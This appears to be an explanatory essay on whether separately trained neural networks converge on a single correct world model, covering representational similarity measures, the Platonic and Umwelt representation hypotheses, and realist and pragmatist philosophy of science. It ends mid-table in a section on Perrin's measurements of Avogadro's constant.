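# Does representational convergence across neural networks imply a single correct world model? Realism and pragmatism about learned world models

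## What it means for two neural networks to represent the world alike

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers, which training adjusts in many small steps. Laboratories train these networks separately, on different data and for different tasks, such as completing sentences or sorting photographs. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have compared what happens inside them and have often found that separately trained networks group the same inputs in similar ways. Some studies also find that more capable networks resemble one another more closely. The networks may each be recovering a structure that exists in the world independently of them, as a realist would hold. Or they may resemble one another only because their makers gave them overlapping data and similar tasks, which is closer to what a pragmatist would expect.

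Huh, Cheung and colleagues gave the debate its present form in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), which argued for the first reading. Phillip Isola, the paper's senior author, said in Quanta Magazine's *Distinct AI Models Seem To Converge On How They Encode Reality* (2026) that half the community finds the idea obvious and the other half finds it "obviously wrong". The strength of the evidence depends largely on which networks are compared. If two networks learned from the same photographs, a growing resemblance might mean only that both have become better at learning the quirks of that collection. Resemblance between networks with different training data is better evidence that they have learned something about the world behind the data, and resemblance between a network trained only on pictures and one trained only on text is better still.

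### Vectors and world models

An artificial neuron computes a single number, its activation, from a weighted sum of its inputs. A layer is a set of neurons that work in parallel, and its activations become the next layer's inputs. When a network processes a picture of a dog, each layer produces a list of numbers, often thousands long, called a vector, or often an embedding. Here, a representation is the vector that a network assigns to an input at some layer.

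A vector is also a point in a space with one dimension per entry, so one can measure the distance between the vectors for two inputs. Within a single network, similar inputs tend to have nearby vectors. In Quanta Magazine's example, a language model's vector for "dog" is close to those for "pet" and "furry" and far from the one for "molasses".

A "world model" is, roughly, an internal structure that lets a system predict its environment and reason about it, but the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell points out in *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* that the field has no agreed definition. She describes a scale of models proposed by the computer scientist Jacob Andreas, with the solar system as the example. At the bottom is a look-up table of memorised answers. Above it, a map can show which planet is closest to the Sun, an orrery (a mechanical model with moving parts) can also show where the planets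 will be tomorrow, and a gravitational simulator can calculate what would happen if the Sun were heavier.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, offer a stricter test and illustrate it with a robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a real living room, and a camera turns the room's state into an image. This step is the observation function, which maps events in the world to what a sensor or a text records of them. The network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear one, can compute the robot's position on a floor plan from the network's activations. Good performance is not enough for them, because a programmer could use a table of move sequences to predict every board position in tic-tac-toe, and few people would say that the table models the game.

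*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) also separates world models meant to capture the hidden structure of a situation from those meant for forecasting and planning. The measures described below apply mostly to the first kind, because they test whether two networks arrange the same inputs in similar ways. Two networks could do so and still differ in what they predict will happen next. Whether a vector is *about* anything in the world is a separate question.

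### Comparing kernels instead of neurons

Two networks cannot be compared by giving both the same picture and checking their lists of activations entry by entry. Training usually starts from random values, so nothing ties the twelfth neuron of one network to the twelfth neuron of another, and the lists may have different lengths. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) note in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* that even if two networks were identical except for the order of their neurons, one could not simply plug the lower half of one into the upper half of the other.

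Researchers get around this problem by comparing relations between inputs. They give each network the same *n* inputs and record how similar its vectors are for every pair, which produces a table with *n* rows and *n* columns called a kernel. The usual measure of similarity is the inner product, calculated by multiplying the matching entries of two vectors and adding up the results. The kernel's size depends only on the number of inputs, so networks with different numbers of neurons can be compared. Reordering the neurons or rotating the whole cloud of points does not change the kernel. Researchers then measure how similar the two networks' kernels are, which the AI researcher Ilia Sucholutsky described to Quanta Magazine as "measuring the similarity of similarities". The result is generally called representational similarity, though much of the literature calls it "alignment", a word with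 another meaning in AI safety.

*Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) argues that a similarity measure should ignore rotation and uniform rescaling but detect some other reversible linear changes, such as stretching the space in one direction only. The paper proves that any measure ignoring all reversible linear changes is useless for wide networks, because once a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs in the comparison, the measure generally gives every such representation the same score.

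Huh and colleagues used the mutual nearest-neighbour score for their main results. For each input *i*, find the *k* inputs that lie closest to it in network A, and call that set $N_A(i)$. Do the same in network B. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two sets have in common:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

The score ranges from 0 to 1. In a simple case with five animals and *k* = 2, two very small networks could each represent an animal by one number, its position on a line.

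| Input | Position in A | Position in B | Two nearest in A | Two nearest in B | Share in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0 | 1 | wolf, cat | cat, wolf | 1 |
| wolf | 1 | 4 | dog, cat | jellyfish, dog | 0.5 |
| cat | 3 | 0 | wolf, dog | dog, wolf | 1 |
| jellyfish | 10 | 6 | octopus, cat | wolf, octopus | 0.5 |
| octopus | 12 | 9 | jellyfish, cat | jellyfish, wolf | 0.5 |

The shares add up to 3.5, and dividing by five gives a score of 0.7.

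Two unrelated networks would also score fairly high here. Each animal has only four possible neighbours and each network picks two of them, so any neighbour that A picks has an even chance of being among B's picks. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) proves that the expected score for unrelated representations is *k*/(*n* − 1), or roughly *k*/*n* when *n* is large. This gives 0.5 in the toy case, but about 0.01 with ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, the setting that Huh and colleagues used for pictures and text. A raw score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing *k* and *n*.

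### What the other measures count and what they ignore

The mutual nearest-neighbour score doesn't measure how far apart items are. If the jellyfish and the octopus in network A moved from positions 10 and 12 to positions 1,000 and 1,002, every entry in the neighbour columns would stay the same.

Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, which Kornblith and colleagues introduced as a way of comparing neural networks, does register such a move. One first centres each kernel, which amounts to measuring every vector from the average of all of them. Then one multiplies the two tables entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides by the overall size of each table:

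$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle \bar K_A, \bar K_B\rangle}{\lVert \bar K_A\rVert\,\lVert \bar K_B\rVert}$$

CKA gives 0.72 for the five animals, and 0.76 after the move. It ignores rotation and overall scale but is sensitive to everything else, including how similar a network makes unrelated things. Huh and colleagues consider this too strict, and ask why it should matter whether two networks agree on exactly how similar an orange is to Bill Gates. The objection is reasonable, but they also report that their first attempts with CKA showed only a very weak trend, so they had seen some results before they settled on comparing neighbours.

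Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) describes it as characterising a brain region or a computer model by the table of distances between its responses to a set of stimuli. Because RSA needs only that table, researchers can use it to compare a person with a monkey, or a brain with a network. A common version ranks all pairs of inputs from nearest to farthest in each system and correlates the two rankings. This ignores how much farther apart one pair is than the next, but unlike the neighbour score, it counts far pairs as well as near ones. For the toy networks, the correlation is 0.55.

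So one pair of networks has scores of 0.70, 0.72 and 0.55, all of them correct. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the notion of representational convergence is still underspecified. Two networks can group the same inputs together but place them at different distances from each other, and one score can rise without another rising.

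Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's representations. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi proposed it in 2015, and Bansal and colleagues developed it. The experimenter freezes the lower layers of network B, which turn an input into a vector, and the upper layers of network A, which turn a vector into an answer, then connects them with one simple layer, usually linear, and trains only that layer. If the hybrid does the task about as well as A did, B's vectors contain the information A's upper layers need, in a form that a simple map can translate. The rise in error over A's is the stitching penalty. The connecting layer has to be simple, or it could learn the task by itself. As a check, Bansal and colleagues stitched in the lower layers of an untrained network and got a high penalty, especially when they replaced many layers.

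Stitching ignores whatever the task does not require. Appending a thousand random numbers to every vector in a network lowers CKA, though the network has lost nothing, whereas a stitching layer can learn to discard the extra entries. But the result holds for one task only, so two networks might stitch together perfectly for telling dogs from cats and organise everything else differently. Stitching also has a direction, since B's lower layers may work well in A when A's would not work in B. It can therefore show that one representation is *better* than another, which a symmetric score cannot do. The two approaches are still related. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) shows mathematically that the similarity of two kernels can put a limit on the error after stitching.

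### Pictures and captions

The comparison so far assumes that both networks receive the same inputs, but a vision model cannot read a sentence. Huh and colleagues therefore took captioned pictures from Wikipedia, gave the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and treated each picture and its caption as one item. Entry (*i*, *j*) of the vision kernel records how similar pictures *i* and *j* are to the vision model, and the same entry of the language kernel records how similar their captions are to the language model. They then compared the kernels as before for every pairing of a layer in one network with a layer in the other, and kept the highest score because nobody knows in advance which layers should match. If the two networks are alike, the word "apple" should relate to the word "orange" roughly as a photograph of an apple relates to a photograph of an orange.

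The method can find only what a picture and its caption share. Huh and colleagues concede that the word "apple" doesn't specify whether the fruit is red or green. Alexei Efros, a Berkeley computer scientist who advised three of the four researchers, thinks they are wrong. He objected in Quanta Magazine that the Wikipedia pictures and captions carry very similar information by design, whereas most of what we encounter in the world is hard to translate between images and text.

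### Three claims in one word

Huh and colleagues (2024) hypothesize that neural networks trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data are converging on one shared statistical model of reality. By this they mean a representation of the joint probability distribution over the events in the world that produce the data. They call their claim the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of the cave, and compare training data to the shadows on the wall.

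"Converging" here covers three claims that need different evidence. The weakest is that networks are similar now, which Bansal and colleagues call "all roads lead to Rome". A single round of measurements can support this claim if the similarity score is clearly above chance.

Convergence in the proper sense is the next claim, that similarity grows as networks become larger or more capable. Showing this requires a series of networks of different ability and a measure that does not rise with size for reasons unrelated to similarity. Bansal and colleagues make a related prediction, "more is better", that stronger networks learn better versions of the same representations, so stitching their lower layers into a weaker network should improve it.

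The third claim is that the growth in similarity leads to one endpoint. No measurement on existing networks can establish this directly, because the claim concerns networks that nobody has built. A rising score may level off well short of 1, and the highest score that Huh and colleagues found between vision and language models was 0.16. Networks might also settle into several groups, with similar representations only within each group. Or networks of the same generation might closely resemble one another while their shared representation keeps changing between generations, without reaching an endpoint. Establishing the third claim therefore requires a theory of what drives the growth, and Huh and colleagues offer one for an idealised world.

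Even if networks converged on a single representation, it need not be accurate. Bansal and colleagues describe an "Anna Karenina scenario", named after Tolstoy's line about happy families, in which all successful networks end up with roughly the same internal representations. Huh and colleagues adopt this scenario and add the condition that the shared representation reflects the reality behind the data.

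## Realism and pragmatism about world models, and what each predicts

Huh and colleagues turn a finding about networks into a realist claim when they add that the shared representation must reflect the reality behind the data. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism and Antirealism* describes a much older dispute over such a claim. Galileo held that the planets orbit the Sun, while Cardinal Bellarmine treated Copernicus's Sun-centred system as a useful instrument for getting the appearances right. Both men could have accepted the same forecast of Mars's position, but they disagreed about whether a good forecast is a reason to believe anything about how the planets are arranged. The same question arises about a network that predicts well, and about many networks that predict well and resemble one another.

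### Three theses of realism

"Realism" in this debate covers three theses:

1. Independence: the world has a definite structure, whatever any observer thinks or perceives.
2. Matching: a world model is correct when it matches that structure.
3. Access: capable learners can find the structure if they have enough data.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Realism* describes a similar set of views in the philosophy of science. Scientific realists recommend believing our best theories, including their descriptions of things nobody can observe, and this commits them to views on what exists and how to read a theory.

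Philosophers usually call Independence "metaphysical realism". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Challenges to Metaphysical Realism* (2001) defines it as the thesis that the objects, properties and relations in the world exist independently of our thoughts about them or perceptions of them. Minds and their products can fit this definition. The taste of an espresso depends on the drinker's mind, but if our descendants all dismissed conscious experiences as illusions, they would be mistaken. Much of what a language model learns from text is also a product of minds that one can be mistaken about. People invented place names and the rules of chess, but a model can be wrong about how a bishop moves.

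One can hold Independence without the other two theses. Some realists think there is very little to the notion of truth, and that calling the sentence "Yeti are vicious" true is just saying that yeti are vicious. They believe in a mind-independent world but have no use for a theory of matching. Others accept Matching but doubt Access, at least for some questions. The encyclopedia's example is whether Socrates sneezed in his sleep the night before he took the hemlock. A realist thinks he either did or did not, and that a model on which he sneezed is right or wrong accordingly. But presumably no trace survives, so even the most capable learner will not find out.

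Putnam (1977) gave the best-known account of metaphysical realism in *Realism and Reason*, just after he had abandoned the view. On this account, each term of a correct theory corresponds to a piece of the world, and the world is so independent of our representations that we might be unable to represent it correctly. Suppose scientists had a theory that was consistent, complete, simple and, as far as anyone could tell, right about every observation. A metaphysical realist must accept that this theory might still be false, since we might all be brains in a vat. Putnam argued that the idea that such a theory could be false makes no sense, because of how words come to refer to things. If it does make sense, it applies to neural networks too. They could all converge on one model that predicted every observation, and the model could still be false. Independence and Matching therefore give no reason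 to expect networks to converge, or to think that the model they share is correct if they do.

In his 1981 book *Reason, Truth and History*, Putnam wrote that metaphysical realists also believe there is exactly one true and complete description of the way the world is. He rejected this too, because he thought that what exists depends partly on the concepts used to describe it. Even if the realists are right, their claim covers only complete descriptions. No neural network has a complete description of the world, and any number of incomplete descriptions can be true together.

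### Convergence in science and convergence in networks

Huh and colleagues need Access most of all. As a precedent for it, they cite "convergent realism", the view of some philosophers that science is converging on truth. Putnam (1975), in *What Is "Realism"?*, explained the idea using the philosopher Richard Boyd's principles that the terms of a mature science typically refer to real things and that its laws are typically approximately true.

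Boyd used these principles to explain a habit of scientists. When physicists replace a theory, they look for a new one that fits the old observations and also contains the old laws as a limiting case, as Einstein's theory of gravity contains Newton's. This is often the hardest way to construct a new theory, and Boyd argued that it works because the old laws were roughly true. Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, disputed the history behind this explanation. The realists' main argument is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true, and the argument from convergence among networks closely resembles it.

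Putnam regarded this kind of realism as an empirical hypothesis, and he kept it when he gave up metaphysical realism. A realist explanation of convergence therefore does not require believing that every possible theory might fail to describe the world correctly. Because the explanation is empirical, evidence can count against it, and it may hold for one science or one kind of network but fail for another.

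Continuity between successive theories in physics is only a loose precedent for convergence between neural networks. Physicists inherit their predecessors' theories and try to preserve them, so some of the continuity is deliberate. Networks that start from random values inherit nothing from each other, so their agreement would be more impressive if their training data didn't come mostly from humans. Another difference is that the conservation of energy is a claim that could be false, while a kernel is a table of similarities that someone has to interpret before it can be true or false of the world.

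Huh and colleagues are also less committed to Independence than the name of their hypothesis suggests. In their idealised world, one can think of an event as the state of the world at some moment, but they also allow treating it merely as a variable that indexes observations. In a footnote, they mention scholars who think Plato's allegory of the cave rejects any notion of a true world state. In that case, they write, the joint distribution of those indices would itself be the Platonic reality. On this reading, the networks converge on the statistics of what cameras and writers record, which a pragmatist could accept.

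### Pragmatism from James to Rorty

Pragmatists judge a world model by what a system can do with it. The tradition began in the United States with an 1878 paper by Charles Sanders Peirce, but it attracted little notice until William James promoted it twenty years later. *The pragmatic theory of truth as developed by Peirce, James, and Dewey* describes pragmatism as both an attitude of looking to outcomes instead of origins and a theory that defines the truth of beliefs by their outcome.

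James (1907), in *Pragmatism's Conception of Truth*, accepts the dictionary definition of truth as the agreement of our ideas with reality, and asks what agreement consists of. The popular answer is that a true idea copies its object. James thinks this works for the dial of a clock, which we can picture with our eyes shut. But few of us can picture the works behind the dial, and it is hard to see what a true idea of the spring's elasticity would copy. He concludes that an idea agrees with reality if it guides us to the thing or helps us deal with it. In his example, someone lost and starving in the woods finds what looks like a cow-path and imagines a house at the end of it. If he follows the path and reaches the house, his thought was true. James thinks it makes no difference whether we say the thought was useful because it was true or true because it was useful.

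James wrote that the true is "only the expedient in the way of our thinking". Some critics took this to mean that any pleasant belief would count as true, which James called a slander. For him, a true belief has to be expedient in the long run, and Ptolemy's astronomy was expedient only for some centuries. A true belief also has to fit both new experience and the truths we already have, which narrowly limits the theories we can accept.

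James's opponents, whom he calls rationalists, argue that the belief that the thing on the wall is a clock is already true even if nobody ever checks, and that a successful check only gives us evidence of its truth. Their objection restates the Matching thesis. James answers that an unverified truth is one that we could verify. This answer is weaker than he supposes, because whether we could verify a belief seems to depend on what the world is already like.

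So a pragmatist of James's kind has some reason to expect agreement. James even describes absolute truth as a vanishing point towards which we imagine all our temporary truths converging. But he also thinks that two formulas sometimes fit everything we know equally well, and that scientists then choose by taste, for elegance or economy. More important for neural networks, James expects true ideas to agree in where they lead. He writes that "all roads lead to Rome", a proverb Bansal and colleagues later applied to neural networks, but by Rome he means the sensory experience that finally confirms an idea. A word for a clock can serve as well as a detailed mental picture of it, since both lead to the same practical results. By that standard, two networks could make the same correct predictions from quite different representations without either representation being truer.

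John Dewey shifted attention from single ideas to inquiry. In *The Quest for Certainty* (1929) he attacked what he called the spectator theory of knowledge, which treats knowing as looking at a finished object without touching it. He held that inquiry starts when a situation is unsettled and ends when the inquirer has settled it, usually by acting. One of the examples in his *Logic* (1938) is a fire alarm in a crowded hall. People need to know where the fire is, where the aisles and exits are, and how the crowd is behaving. They don't need to know the number of seats, so their account of the hall can leave it out. A ticket seller has a different purpose and needs a different account of the same hall. The training objective of a neural network plays a part roughly similar to that of purpose in this example, since it determines which features of the input are worth encoding.

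In *Philosophy and the Mirror of Nature* (1979), Richard Rorty objected to the idea of the mind as a mirror that reflects the world more or less accurately. He preferred to treat knowledge as what people can justify to one another, since nobody can step outside every description to compare one of them with the world itself. Similarly, CKA and the mutual nearest-neighbour score compare one network's representations with another's, not with the world. Realists therefore need a further argument that the representations match the world, whereas Rorty would have rejected the demand for such a comparison. Few scientists who favour pragmatism go that far, and most still talk about representations and measure how similar they are.

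### Peirce's final opinion

Peirce, who started the pragmatist tradition, expected inquirers to converge. *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (Peirce, 1878) proposes that we clarify an idea by considering what practical effects its object might have. To call something hard, for instance, is to say that many other substances will not scratch it. Peirce applied the same rule to reality. He first defined the real as that whose characters do not depend on what anybody thinks they are, which is close to Independence. He then asked what difference being real makes, and found the answer in how investigators behave. One person measures the velocity of light from the transits of Venus, another from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others use the laboratory methods of Fizeau and Foucault. They may get different results at first, but as they improve their methods, the results move "steadily together toward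 a destined centre". For Peirce, the truth is the opinion on which all who investigate are fated to agree in the end, and the real is what that opinion represents.

Peirce thought that no one could escape this opinion by taking a different point of view or selecting different facts. If the human race died out and another arose with a talent for investigation, he thought it would reach the same opinion. Few realists have predicted convergence so boldly, although Peirce called it a hope that scientists share and offered no proof. Dewey, who opposed the spectator theory, described Peirce's definition of truth as the best he knew. Putnam called the belief in such an ideal theory "Peircean realism", and thought that metaphysical realism became incoherent when its defenders tried to claim more than Peirce had.

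However, Peirce did not think agreement was sufficient for truth. He wrote that human perversity might cause everyone to accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as the human race lasts, but that this would not make it the opinion to which investigation leads. By this standard, agreement among networks counts for little if it comes from a bias in their shared data. Peirce's astronomers and physicists were also all trying to measure one quantity, whereas networks trained on different tasks may have no common target to converge on.

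### The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis

Peirce's prediction leaves little room for the inquirer's body and senses, which the biologist Jakob von Uexküll made central. Early in the twentieth century he began to use *Umwelt*, a German word for "environment", for the part of the world that an animal can sense and act on. His most famous example is the tick. It waits on a twig until it smells butyric acid, which the skin of mammals gives off, then drops and uses touch and warmth to find a place to bite. Hardly anything else around it matters to it. Bees and people in the same meadow also have different Umwelten, since bees can't see red but can see ultraviolet light, which shows them patterns on flowers that we can't see.

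Bosch, Sommers and colleagues (2026) apply this idea to neural networks in *The Umwelt Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that a system's Umwelt determines its representations. The constraints that shape an animal's Umwelt include its surroundings, senses, means of acting, goals and energy supply. For a neural network, they include the architecture, training data and learning objective. Two systems should represent things alike where their constraints overlap and differently elsewhere. The researchers call this partial alignment, meaning that only some systems share representations, and those systems share only some of them.

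Under such constraints, every representation is a compromise, and more detail can make it worse. Bosch and colleagues cite an estimate that a brain would have to be about ten times larger to process the whole visual field as sharply as the centre of gaze. An animal under attack by a predator is also better off with a blurred signal that arrives in time. Similarly, a network that recognises dog breeds detects different image features from one that finds tumours, and Bosch and colleagues regard neither as objectively the better world model.

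Bosch and colleagues criticize a group of views they call Universality, with the Platonic Representation Hypothesis as the main example. On these views, there is one best way to represent the world, and all capable systems tend towards it. Bosch and colleagues take Universality to imply that a dimension of a representation shared by all good systems captures the true structure of the world, while a dimension found in only one system is that system's error. They draw this reading from the Anna Karenina scenario, which Bansal and colleagues had meant to apply to whole networks, and extend it to single dimensions.

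Bosch and colleagues reply that many differences are too systematic to be private errors. For instance, most image classifiers with standard training rely heavily on texture, whereas people rely more on overall shape. This is a good argument against treating all differences as random noise, but it does not show that the differences are adaptations. Errors can also be systematic, as when a bathroom scale always reads two kilograms too high. Relying on texture might work well for the classifier's training task and still be a fault in a system that has to recognise objects in unfamiliar conditions.

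Realists need not accept the Anna Karenina reading. Ultraviolet patterns on petals exist whether or not anyone sees them, so a bee that detects them represents a part of the world that people miss. Its difference from us is not an error by realist standards either. Likewise, the first network to learn some real regularity would differ from all the others until they learned it too.

A box in the paper compares realism and pragmatism about world models. Realists hold that world models mirror nature, so convergence should be global and any deviation shows that a system has not finished learning. Pragmatists hold that world models are maps for action, which need to capture only the differences that matter to a system's goals. A hunting tiger, for example, needs to know where its prey is and what actions it can take, but it does not need to simulate every particle. Pragmatists explain the resemblance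 between vision models and language models by saying that both must represent the same coarse causal structure to perform well. Where demands differ, they hold that several world models may be equally good.

Bosch and colleagues recommend pragmatism to neuroscientists because it is closer to what neuroscientists already do, which is to look for relations between environments, objectives, brains and behaviour. They do not try to settle the philosophical dispute, and their hypothesis is compatible with Independence. They write that each system inhabits its own "slice of reality", which implies that there is a reality for each system to inhabit a slice of.

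Bosch and colleagues also allow that some representations may be universal. Vision, touch, whiskers and echolocation supply very different information, but all can reveal a solid object in an animal's path, so perhaps every animal represents obstacles. If so, their explanation would be that animals' needs overlap. They explain the resemblance among today's networks in the same way. People took the photographs, named the categories and chose the training objectives, so the networks all share a human-centred Umwelt.

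Huh and colleagues concede much of this. They acknowledge that researchers often try to imitate human reasoning and performance, which could push networks towards human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence are possible. To explain why networks resemble brains, they suggest that both may face similar constraints from their tasks and data. Bosch and colleagues offered a very similar explanation two years later.

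### What each position predicts

In *Lecture II*, James says that the chemist Wilhelm Ostwald used to ask his students how the world would differ if one view or its rival were true. If he could find no difference, he thought the choice between them was meaningless. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap similarly dismissed the dispute over the reality of the external world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that realism and its denial were both "pseudo-statements" without cognitive content. Ostwald's question has clearer answers for the two hypotheses about neural networks. The realist column below follows the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, and the pragmatist column the Umwelt Representation Hypothesis.

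| Question | Realist prediction | Pragmatist prediction |
|---|---|---|
| How far does convergence extend? | To all sufficiently capable general-purpose systems, whatever their architecture or type of data | To systems with overlapping constraints, and only as far as the overlap goes |
| What does a difference between two systems mean? | At least one of them has made an error or not finished learning | Each may have adapted well to different constraints |
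| What does more scale do? | It brings systems closer to a single representation | It makes each system better at its own tasks, and separate clusters remain where constraints differ |
| What does a change of task do? | Little, once a system is good at many tasks | It changes what the system represents |
| What does a change of sensor do? | Little, if the new sensor carries the same information; otherwise it limits how similar two systems can become | It changes what the system represents, even in a very capable system |

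Few of these predictions follow from realism or pragmatism alone. Independence and Matching do imply that if two models contradict each other, at least one is wrong. But models can differ without contradicting each other. Huh and colleagues mention one system that predicts protein structures and another that keeps a car in its lane. Both could be entirely accurate yet have almost nothing in common, because they cover different parts of the world.

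It is often unclear whether two networks' vectors contradict each other. One network may place dogs nearest to wolves and another may place them nearest to cats. Both are right if the first reflects ancestry and the second reflects which animals live in people's homes.

To predict general convergence, a realist has to add Access and two further assumptions. The first is that the systems receive information about the same parts of the world. The second is that a match with the world leaves only one way of arranging the inputs, apart from differences such as rotation, which the similarity measures ignore. Huh and colleagues accordingly limit their hypothesis to systems that must do well on many tasks, noting that special-purpose systems may find effective shortcuts "detached from reality". Where two kinds of input carry different information, they expect similarity to rise only to a cap, which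 depends on how much information the inputs share and on each model's capacity. For example, touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour, so a model that learns by touch could never fully match a visual model.

Given this cap, realists and pragmatists both expect systems with different sensors to differ in how they represent information that only one of them can detect. They still disagree about information that both can detect. A realist expects two capable systems to organize it in the same way, whereas a pragmatist expects that only if the systems also need it for similar purposes.

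Pragmatism alone implies even less about convergence. If two models serve their purposes equally well, a pragmatist has no grounds for calling one of them an error. But pragmatism doesn't settle how many good models there are. If one structure served every purpose best, pragmatists should expect all capable systems to end up with it. Huh and colleagues rely on something like this when they describe a representation of reality as a structure that is useful across many tasks. Their argument for a realist conclusion uses a premise about usefulness that James could have accepted. Bosch and colleagues can predict separate clusters only by adding that different tasks and bodies favour different structures, even in large systems.

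They also have to assume that systems under the same constraints will find the same solution. James's equally good formulas are one reason to doubt this. Another is that networks develop systematic differences when researchers vary only their random starting values, a finding Bosch and colleagues cite in their own support. These networks have the same architecture, training data and objective, and so the same Umwelt by the paper's description. Their differences therefore can't be adaptations to different constraints. The differences may reflect several equally good solutions, or they may be the noise that Bosch and colleagues say their opponents see everywhere.

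Realists and pragmatists disagree most about the effects of scale. Bosch and colleagues doubt that a bee would acquire human representations even with more brain capacity and data, since its other constraints would remain. They also consider whether one enormous model might contain all Umwelten. They predict that it would need some way of selecting relevant information, so only parts of it would resemble any particular animal or person. A realist could welcome such a model as the endpoint of convergence, because it would include whatever each narrower system had got right. Bosch and colleagues set these scenarios aside in a footnote as unhelpful for explaining the differences observed between species, but they are the most important cases for predicting how representations will change as networks grow.

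Both sides can also explain away results that count against them. A realist can say that two large networks differ because they are not yet large enough. A pragmatist can attribute agreement between two very different systems to constraints that overlap at a deeper level, as Bosch and colleagues do for the light-sensitive cells that evolved independently several times.

Huh and colleagues found that CLIP, a model that learns from images together with their captions, resembles language models less after further training on image classification alone. A pragmatist would expect this, because the task has changed. A realist can reply that a narrower task puts less pressure on a network to represent the world in general.

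A better test would fix the constraints in advance and vary only scale. Researchers could give two groups of networks overlapping information but very different tasks, estimate the maximum similarity between their representations that the shared information allows, and then make the networks larger. If similarity kept rising towards that maximum, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis would gain support. If it levelled off well below the maximum while each group kept improving at its own tasks, the Umwelt Representation Hypothesis would look more plausible.

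## The argument from convergence to a single correct model

Even if such a test favoured the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, showing that one world model is correct would take several further steps. Gyges takes all of them in *On The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. On this view, any system that integrates more information about more things approaches "one and only one shared way of representing things", and no other way is more correct or complete. Gyges acknowledges that Huh and colleagues never say this outright, and that one of them did not mean to advocate "wholesale, unelaborated Platonism".

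Landau and Keren (*The Concept of Representation in ML*, 2026) distinguish a modest reading of the hypothesis, that networks come to share a statistical model of whatever generates their data, from a strong reading, that they are recovering the structure of reality. They find the strong reading hard to avoid because Huh and colleagues connect their hypothesis with convergent realism.

The strong conclusion needs four premises:

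1. Convergence: separately trained networks come to share internal structure as they grow more capable.
2. Recovery: the best explanation is that each network is recovering a structure the world has independently of observers.
3. Sufficiency: sharing that structure is enough for a network to represent the world correctly.
4. Uniqueness: at most one structure is correct.

Convergence, Recovery and Sufficiency together imply that at least one correct structure exists and that capable networks are approaching it. Uniqueness rules out a second correct structure. Gyges defends Uniqueness by arguing that there is only one world, but one world could have several correct models, just as one city can have several accurate maps.

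Each premise needs its own evidence. Similarity scores bear on Convergence once researchers subtract the similarity expected by chance. Recovery depends on what causes the similarity, so the relevant evidence is mathematical results about what networks learn and experiments with data that people did not produce. Sufficiency would be false if two networks could share a structure and both be wrong about the world, and Uniqueness would be false if two different world models were equally accurate and neither contained a mistake.

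### The no-miracles argument

Recovery is an inference to the best explanation, which means concluding that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any rival. The main argument for scientific realism has the same form. Putnam argued in 1975 that on any view other than realism, scientific success would have to be miraculous. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the argument, our best theories make astonishingly accurate predictions. That accuracy would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth, but we should expect it if they are roughly true, so we should prefer the explanation without the miracle. In the version for neural networks, the apparent miracle is that networks with different training data and objectives arrange the same inputs in similar ways.

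The philosopher Bas van Fraassen denies that the success of science needs an explanation of this kind. He compares successful theories to well-adapted organisms. Scientists drop the theories that fail, so we should expect the surviving ones to succeed. The comparison suits neural networks at least as well, since training changes a network until it makes few errors, and developers then release the networks that perform best. This selection explains why released networks predict well, but it does not yet explain why they resemble one another inside, since many different internal arrangements might pass the same tests.

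Van Fraassen also objects that the best available explanation may only be "the best of a bad lot". If nobody has thought of the true explanation, even a careful ranking of the others will not identify it. This objection is serious for neural networks because researchers have had only a few years to think of reasons why vision and language models should resemble each other.

### Perrin's measurements and the value of independence

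The convergence argument starts from agreement, not from success as the no-miracles argument does. Scientists often treat agreement between different methods as strong evidence that something exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Ian Hacking's example of small dense bodies in blood platelets, which appear under both light and electron microscopes. The two instruments use very different physical processes, so it would be an extraordinary coincidence if both showed the same bodies when nothing was there. The agreement would be much less impressive if scientists had adjusted one instrument until its images matched the other's.

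The most famous case is the French physicist Jean Perrin's argument for the existence of molecules. *Brownian Movement and Molecular Reality* (Perrin, 1910) begins with the constant motion of microscopic grains in water, which the naturalist Robert Brown described in 1827. The physicist Louis-Georges Gouy had shown that the motion continued at night in the countryside, far from traffic, and did not change when he cut the light a thousandfold. Perrin thought that water molecules were knocking the grains about, and he set out to calculate Avogadro's constant, *N*, which is the number of molecules in a fixed amount of any substance (18 grams, in the case of water).

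Perrin reasoned that equal-sized grains in water should thin out with height, just as air does on a mountain. If there are $n_0$ grains per unit of volume at one level and $n$ at a height $h$ above it, then

$$\ln\frac{n_0}{n}=\frac{3\,w\,h}{2W}$$

where $w$ is the weight of a grain minus the buoyancy of the water, and $W$ is its average energy of motion. Counting grains at different heights therefore gives $W$. Perrin assumed that a grain behaves like a very large molecule and so has the same average energy as a gas molecule at the same temperature. The total energy of a gram-molecule of gas was already known, and dividing it by $W$ gives *N*.

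In *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*, Coko reports the values physicists had by the end of 1908. Perrin's figure came from about 13,000 grains and 16,000 readings.

| Method | Value of *N*, in units of 10²³ |
|---|---|
| Viscosity of gases | about 7 |
| Charge of the electron (Cavendish Laboratory) | 4.3 to 9.6 |
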